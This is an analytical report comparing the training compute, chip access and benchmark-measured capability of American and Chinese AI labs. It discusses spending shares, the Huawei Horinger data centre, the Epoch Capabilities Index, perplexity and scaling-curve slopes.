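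Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these figures with the cost of the models that each company released. Because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it, they matched each year of spending with models released up to one quarter later. They converted each model's FLOP into chip hours, assuming for most models the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. They then converted chip hours into dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip hour. The table gives their central estimates, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

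| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 35 times as much on development. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 23 times as much on development.

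The Chinese shares are less certain than they look in the table. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and the 90% interval for its cost is $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies. That 12% is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed the models' final runs but could not remove the research behind them. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its $216 million covers only computing services bought from other firms and leaves out research on its own hardware.

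These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long final run does, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, final runs would still make up only about 17% of its FLOP, compared with 9.6% of its spending.

Denain and Wu expected a company behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide errors on each.

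### How the choice changes a lab's efficiency

Suppose two labs each spend $200 million on development compute and release models with identical benchmark scores. Lab A spends 9.6% of its budget on the final run, as OpenAI did, and Lab B spends 22.6%, as MiniMax did. A dollar buys about 4.45 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming $2 per chip hour, 25% utilisation and the H800's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

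| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Development compute | $200 million | $200 million |
| Final run, cost | $19.2 million | $45.2 million |
| Final run, FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency by final run (B = 1) | 2.4 | 1 |
| Efficiency by development compute (B = 1) | 1 | 1 |

Lab A is 2.4 times as efficient as Lab B when judged by final runs, but the two are equal when judged by development compute. Lab A has the better recipe, and anyone who used it could train the same model for $19.2 million. But to develop that recipe, Lab A spent $26 million more than Lab B on experiments and synthetic data.

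A third lab might learn Lab A's methods from publications or former employees. If it spent $20 million on experiments and $19.2 million on the final run, it would be as efficient as Lab A when measured by final-run compute and about five times as efficient when measured by development compute. This advantage would come from arriving later and would shrink if the third lab had to find the next improvement itself.

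OpenAI's models come close to this example. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, yet its final run probably used about a sixth as much compute. Measured by final-run compute, OpenAI's efficiency rose more than sixfold in six months. Meanwhile, its research compute budget was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. An annual budget covers several models and long-term research, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it went to GPT-5.

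Most comparisons of American and Chinese models use final-run compute because it is the only kind outsiders can estimate model by model. Development spending is available for only a few companies, and only as annual totals.

### Total access to chips

Analysts usually state total access to compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned more chips than any of these, but used many for cloud customers, advertising and content recommendations. The five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute,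 so a country's total is a poor measure of what its labs can use.

In December 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the five largest American developers have about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones, and that the United States as a whole has about eight times as much as China. These ratios imply that the top five developers hold a larger share of national compute in the United States than in China. For example, if the five American developers held half of their country's compute, the five Chinese developers would hold 40% of theirs.

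People inside Chinese labs have described a gap at least as large. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit at Tsinghua University that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

The gap is much smaller when measured by electric power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. But these totals include many data centres that contain no AI chips, and Chinese AI chips do less computation per watt.

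Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how large that second difference can be. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Condensed vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans showed that three of them were running. Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

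The estimate for the Horinger data centre is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use at 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Colossus 2 therefore gets roughly two and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger.

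Several companies can share a data center, so comparing two sites does not compare two labs. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2 alongside its owner, and Horinger probably serves many customers. Most leading Chinese developers have depended on Nvidia chips for training. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Chinese companies rent some of their chips outside China over the internet, and a count of chips inside the country would miss these. In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to restrict this remote access, which *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses.

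Even so, Horinger is large enough for a frontier training run. Large clusters of Huawei chips have had poor utilisation, but even at 10% of peak speed the whole site could perform the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of V4-Pro's pre-training in about two weeks, and the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch estimates for GPT-5 in a little over three months. In practice, connecting so many chips for one run is difficult, and other customers need them. The calculation suggests that a shortage of chips limits the size of any one Chinese training run less than it limits the other work that needs the same chips, including experiments, generating synthetic data and serving customers.

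### Who uses these ratios

The Institute for Progress (IFP) favours tighter limits on chip exports to China. In *The H20 Problem*, an earlier article about a chip Nvidia made slow enough to stay within the American limits, IFP called for more effective controls and quicker updates to them. It quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. A ratio of 10 to 1 supports IFP's position, because it suggests that the controls have kept Chinese labs short of compute and that relaxing them would give up an advantage.

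Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses almost the same national ratio, 9 to 1, to argue that the United States could develop frontier AI more slowly without losing its lead. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Epoch's figures give a rough idea of how much compute China would have if it did. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If the American total was eight times China's, China had at most 1.8 million, about as much as OpenAI alone.

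Nvidia benefits if the gap is seen as small, because export controls reduce its sales. Blablová and Rahman report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China is "right behind us" and that he lobbied President Trump in 2025 to allow sales of the H20. They agree that Chinese chips have improved quickly, but expect China to remain at least one generation behind in hardware unless export controls weaken or China solves several manufacturing problems unusually fast.

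## Putting Chinese and American models on one capability scale

A scaling comparison plots capability against training compute. Anyone can test a model's capability through its public service, but the choice of test can change which lab is ahead and by how much. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

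### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. As two labs' models approach that limit, the gap between their scores shrinks even if the weaker lab is not catching up.

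Many scores are also missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would have. Labs stop reporting old benchmarks when scores level off, and few people run new benchmarks on old models.

Labs also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra reached 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. An analyst measuring a Chinese model's distance from the American frontier would therefore use a different American model for each subject. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found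 a similar pattern in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first on their new set of 206 professional tasks, but they rated it poor at software engineering.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

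expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the same S-shaped curve that relates scores to compute, with capability in place of the logarithm of compute. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

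Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores, because none is known in advance. If models that do well elsewhere mostly fail a benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty and gives a model that passes it a high capability. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. The calculation doesn't use compute, release date or developer. A relation between ECI and compute is therefore a finding about the models, unlike the relation that appears when an analyst has estimated compute from scores.

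The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports capabilities for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and uses developers' reports for the other 14. Before fitting its capability index, it rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest score possible given faulty questions counts as 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a math benchmark, 43% of the questions in the easier tiers had errors, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. A model needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

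### An example with two models

Suppose model A scores 60% on WeirdML and 75% on ARC-AGI, while model B scores 45% and 60%. If the difficulties and slopes are already known, rearranging the formula gives the capability that each score implies:

C = D + ln(y / (1 − y)) / α

| Model | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Capability from WeirdML | Capability from ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 150.5 | 150.6 |
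| B | 45% | 60% | 142.9 | 147.3 |

A's two scores give matching capability estimates, but B's give estimates more than four points apart, so the fitted value falls between them. ARC-AGI gets more weight because its score changes more for a given change in capability. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, the information in a score grows roughly with the square of the slope of score against capability, which gives ARC-AGI nearly seven times the weight of WeirdML. B's fitted capability is about 146.7, four points below A's.

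The example also shows why stitching works. If A had taken only WeirdML and B only ARC-AGI, both would have scored 60%, but the formula would still put A about three points ahead.

Two models and two benchmarks would be too few to estimate the difficulties and slopes reliably. They would provide four scores for six unknowns. Choosing the scale would fix two of the unknowns, but the other four could be set to match almost any four scores, leaving no data to check the statistical model. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 253 unknowns, or about five per unknown.

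### Intervals and assumptions

A single score is weak evidence of a model's capability. Epoch's prior is that results on a typical benchmark scatter by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%. With this much noise, a score of 60% on WeirdML gives a 90% interval of about 8 points either way on the capability scale. The same score on ARC-AGI gives an interval of about 3 points either way. Using four independent benchmarks whose scores rise as steeply with capability as ARC-AGI's would narrow the interval to about 1.6 points either way.

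Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which predates the current method, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is almost 7 points wide, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both placed higher on the same ranking, were only 4 points apart.

The order of two models can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If Epoch has overestimated a benchmark's difficulty, the error raises the estimated capability of every model that took it, and much of the error cancels when one model's estimate is subtracted from another's. Epoch now fits the index with a Bayesian method that produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, so an analyst can count how often model A ranks above model B across those sets. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, lists direct comparison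 between models as one benefit of the method. Epoch fixed the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two models have no interval and every other interval describes a distance from them.

The intervals measure uncertainty on the assumption that the statistical model is correct. Its largest assumption is that one number can describe an AI model's capability. Under the formula, a more capable AI model should do better on every benchmark, so the formula cannot represent one lab leading in mathematics and another in software engineering. Ho and colleagues found that predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors partly depended on the developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench,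 which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

The formula also determines which gains in score count as equal. Epoch AI treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal in principle to a rise from 140 to 150, but that equality depends on assuming an S-curve of a particular shape. When Epoch launched the index, it checked the scale against an outside measure, METR's time horizon, and found that 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate.

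A model with a high ECI may not do practical work well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### Averages, votes and refreshed questions

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of tests. It runs the tests itself, so every model faces similar conditions. An average is easy to understand, but someone has to choose the weights, and if a model is missing a test, someone has to run it or estimate the score. In the example above, equal weights would give A 67.5% and B 52.5%. When the company replaces saturated tests with harder ones, every model's average falls, and scores from before and after the change can't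 be compared.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on human preferences. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then fits a rating R to each model so that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

This is close to the ECI formula, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. Users keep writing new requests, so a developer cannot train on a fixed list of answers. But people may prefer a confident or well-formatted answer to a correct one, and easy requests do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI leaves out these ratings because its formula requires scores between zero and one.

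LiveBench regularly replaces its questions with new ones based on recent material, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Its answers can be checked by a program. Its overall score averages results across categories, so it shares the problem of choosing weights. New questions may also be harder or easier than the ones they replace, which makes it harder to compare a model tested this year with one tested last year.

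### What a gap of 2.7% means

News reports sometimes describe the best Chinese model as 2.7% or 3% behind the best American one. On Arena, ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 differ by 2.7%, and Arena's rating formula gives the weaker model a 44% chance of winning a vote against the stronger one. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, no model's chance of winning would change, but the gap between these two would become 8%.

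The ECI has the same problem. A model at 161.5 is 2.7% below one at 166. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50, the scores would be 61.5 and 66, a difference of 6.8%, though the gap would still be 4.5 points. By the formula, a 4.5-point gap at this level corresponds to a difference of about 5.5 percentage points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI.

A lab can also appear to be catching up on a single benchmark when it is not. Two models 10 ECI points apart differ by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI if their ECI scores are 140 and 150, but by only about half a percentage point if their scores are 170 and 180.

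To convert a gap into compute, an analyst needs the slope of a scaling curve. If a tenfold increase in compute added 10 ECI points, a 4.5-point gap would correspond to 2.8 times as much compute. If it added 20 points, the same gap would correspond to 1.7 times as much. Both figures assume that the two models lie on the same curve. The labs' actual compute could differ by far more or far less, because one lab's methods may be more efficient than the other's.

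### Can one number stand for ability?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to a large collection of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models. It compares two established ways of inferring abilities from scores with a new one.

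One established approach, taken from research on human intelligence, assumes that a few hidden factors explain why people or models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Kearns found that the dominant factor among language models appeared to be a proxy for their size. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a method that extracts what the scores have in common will pick up size first. This problem does not arise in studies of people because they have no comparable quantity.

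The other approach is the observational scaling law of Ruan and colleagues, which summarises benchmark scores by their principal components, the combinations of scores that capture the most variation. Kearns argues that the first component is again mostly model size, and that the method also treats measurement noise as ability. In Kearns's own statistical model, size affects several abilities, which in turn affect scores with some error. This model predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the observational scaling law did.

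Kearns did not test the ECI, but it also reduces many scores to one number, so the concern probably applies. Some link with size is expected in a scaling comparison, since more compute usually means a larger model. But the index could distort the comparison by favoring one way of using compute. For example, factual-recall benchmarks such as SimpleQA Verified and TriviaQA probably raise the ECI of mixture-of-experts models relative to their training compute, because every expert stores facts. A dense model trained with the same number of operations would gain less from them. An analyst could check this by recalculating the index without those benchmarks.

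### Benchmark selection by developers

Developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a model's scores scatter by 10 percentage points around what its capability predicts, and its developer runs ten benchmarks but publishes only the best five. The published scores will be about 7 percentage points too high on average. If the benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the scores are near 50%, this adds about 3 points to the model's ECI. The index does not correct for this, because it treats a missing score as carrying no information.

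Epoch reduces selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish a model's results even when they are poor. It uses developers' scores mostly for older benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, so selective reporting should matter less for current models. Launch tables, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K3, remain open to selective reporting because the company chooses which results to include.

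Selection can bias independent rankings too. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

### Tuning to public tests

A model's score on a public benchmark can rise because its training data included the questions, or because its developer tuned it on very similar tasks, without the model becoming equally better at other work. If tuning lifts a model from 50% to 60% on benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, its implied capability on those benchmarks rises by 4 ECI points. If half the benchmarks were affected, the overall index would rise by about 2 points, half the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

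Epoch says there is some evidence that developers tune open-weight models to benchmarks more aggressively than proprietary ones, which would make the gap between the two look smaller than it is. Because most leading Chinese models have open weights and most leading American ones do not, this would also make Chinese labs look closer to the frontier and more compute-efficient than they are.

A fair test would measure each model on public benchmarks and on new or private questions of the same kind. If both American and Chinese models lost 5 points on the new questions, those questions might just be harder. If the American models lost 5 and the Chinese models lost 12, the extra 7 points would be evidence of tuning to the public benchmarks, provided the two groups had similar scores on them. But specialisation can produce the same gap if the new questions cover different subjects. New tests such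 as GDPx, which covers new Chinese models and the leading American ones, provide the scores on new questions.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how well the pre-trained versions of 19 open-weight models predicted text written after all of them had been trained. This measurement and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. That is indirect evidence against large differences in tuning among these models, which would have weakened the relation. But the study included no closed models, so it could not detect a bonus that all open-weight models share. The formula also attributes any steady rise in scores at a fixed level of text prediction to release date, so tuning that became steadily more common would look like progress over time.

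### Unequal reasoning effort

Longer reasoning before an answer usually raises a model's score without adding to its training compute. On a plot of score against training compute, it therefore moves the model straight up and makes its developer's training look more efficient.

The original ECI paper listed each reasoning setting separately. Claude Opus 4, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, scored 2.26 on the paper's capability scale. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens, scored 2.22. The newer model was slightly ahead with a quarter of the reasoning allowance, so the two figures understate how much Anthropic's training had improved.

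The current index lists each model once, using its highest score on each benchmark across all settings. That measures the best a model can do, but it also raises the scores of models that testers have run more often. If chance moves a result by 3 percentage points from one run to the next, the best of four equally good settings will on average be about 3 points above the true score, while a single run will not. If testers run American models at several effort levels and a Chinese model at only one, this favours the American models.

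Giving every model the same number of reasoning tokens would not make the effort equal either. Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so each token it generates takes about twice as much arithmetic. For closed models, outsiders can only compare tokens, time or price. A fuller comparison would plot each model's score against the resources used per answer, then compare models at equal resource use.

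### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text, before post-training teaches it to follow instructions or reason. Measuring it requires no benchmark questions.

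Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

T is the number of tokens, and L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, so a loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

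OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models still made large gains in capability during the slow period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning.

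Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss curve of Anthropic's models, called loss an excellent research tool and described three drawbacks of using it as a limit on development. Kaplan also set OpenAI's losses beside capabilities from Anthropic's internal index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for that index and added many private benchmarks, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the public ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

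| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses.

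Kaplan also repeated a disclosure that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had made the same day. They said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so those Claude models used at most about ten times as much. They gave no lower limit, but outsiders usually don't have even an upper limit from the developer of a closed model.

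### Whether shared losses would allow a direct comparison

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published cannot be compared directly because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Differences in tokens are enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. One splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and the other splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.75. Both have a total loss of 225, which means they gave the whole text the same probability, although the second model's loss per token looks much better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the difference:

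bits per byte = (T × L) / (bytes × ln 2)

Both models come out at 0.32 bits per byte. The correction matters even when comparing models from one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the concern that its chart may not account for this. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99. If a new tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens for the same text, loss per token would rise by about 11%, slightly more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

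The choice of text could also matter. A lab that trains on more code should predict code better without necessarily improving at everything else. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this objection to OpenAI's chart, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample of code is small. Ivanov's main result was similar for web pages, code and miscellaneous text, which suggests that the choice of text makes little difference among open-weight models.

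Ivanov also converted losses to a form that does not depend on tokens, so a common scale for pre-training is technically possible. Outsiders can measure the loss on a given text themselves for Chinese models whose developers release the pre-trained weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run their own models on the same text or let an auditor do it. The text would need to stay secret until the models are tested, since a lab could otherwise train on it.

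The comparison would also need each model's training compute. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. With several models from each lab, an analyst could fit the formula L = c / C^γ + h and compare the labs' levels and slopes without using benchmarks. But the losses would have to be very precise. If γ were 0.05, a 1% error in the removable part of the loss (L − h) would change the estimated compute by about 22%, and a 4% error would more than double it.

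A curve of loss against compute would compare only pre-training. Ivanov estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, open-weight reasoning models gained 6.9 ECI points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace came from something other than better text prediction. Two labs with identical curves could therefore release models with very different capabilities.

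## The scaling curve of a single model family

With a capability index on the vertical axis, the slope of a family's scaling curve is the number of index points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. The level is its height at a chosen amount of compute, C₀:

capability = level at C₀ + slope × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Suppose lab A gains 10 points from each tenfold increase, lab B gains 8, and the two are equal at 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, A has gained 20 points. B needs 20 / 8 = 2.5 tenfold increases to gain as many, which takes it to 10^26.5 FLOP, about 3.2 times A's compute. In general, to match A at compute C, B needs A's compute multiplied by

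(C / C₀)^(s_A / s_B − 1)

where s_A and s_B are the two slopes. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays the same at every scale. The table compares lab B with a version of B that has A's slope but a level 5 points lower.

| A's compute (FLOP) | Ratio B needs, slope of 8 | Ratio B needs, slope of 10 but 5 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.0 | 3.2 |
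| 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁶ | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁷ | 5.6 | 3.2 |

Both ratios are 3.2 at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a comparison at that scale alone could not distinguish the two cases. With the lower slope, B is the more efficient lab below 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What labs have published about their slopes

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, has published a detailed scaling study, *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. Their experiments used between about 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For each mixture-of-experts design, they divided the compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss by the compute the mixture-of-experts model used.

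The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grew as the share of active experts fell and as compute increased. With 3.1% of experts active, Tian and colleagues predicted an advantage of more than 7 times at 10²² FLOP. Their fitted coefficients imply that this advantage rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, from 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 7.2 at 10²². It would reach 11.5 at 10²⁴ if the trend held that far beyond the tested range. A dense model's compute would therefore have to grow 12.6 times to match a tenfold increase in the mixture-of-experts model's compute, which makes the mixture-of-experts curve about 10% steeper.

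Ant then tested the prediction at a larger scale by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using about a seventh of the compute. But pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 1,900 times as much compute as training Ant's mixture-of-experts model.

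Some published exponents that look like slopes of a scaling curve instead describe how to divide a compute budget. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, reports that parameters and training data should grow in about equal proportion as the budget increases.

In Ant's fit, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.51 for mixture-of-experts models and C^0.54 for dense ones. These exponents don't measure how fast the loss falls.

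Moonshot claims that K3's scaling efficiency is 2.5 times K2's, and Meta's main published figure is also a single ratio. Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, after rebuilding its pre-training methods over nine months. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. That would be under 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of Maverick's training compute. The announcement doesn't give the slope or the range of the small models, so the saving could be larger or smaller for bigger runs.

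Meta also reported that, during reinforcement learning, success on the training tasks rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy rose on tasks the model had not seen. Outsiders cannot convert steps into FLOP without knowing how many attempts each step used and how long they were.

The loss curves that Pachocki and Kaplan published for OpenAI and Anthropic have release dates on the horizontal axis, so their slopes show the change in loss per year, which reflects both larger training runs and better methods. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that a lab can shift its measured loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation.

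The slopes of two labs' loss-against-compute curves are not comparable if the labs used different text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for small Transformers, the standard design for language models. An earlier study with the same tokenizer and slightly different data found 0.092 to 0.106, while the Chinchilla study, with a different tokenizer and different data, found 0.154. Halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute at 0.093, but about 90 times as much at 0.154. The text and the tokenizer may explain much of this difference, so the exponents alone do not show that one training recipe has a far steeper curve.

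*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models trained on different collections of text, so it measures them with ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, even though the results are noisier.

### How similar model families are

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, provides the broadest evidence on differences between families. It fits over 1,000 scaling laws to training records for 485 models from more than 40 families, using the formula L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e. All five constants often differed greatly between families, including α and β, which determine how quickly extra parameters and extra data reduce the loss.

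However, families with a larger α usually also had a larger a, so their loss started higher and fell faster. Over a limited range of sizes, curves with different constants can therefore be nearly the same. This makes it risky to compare one fitted exponent from each lab, even when both curves fit well.

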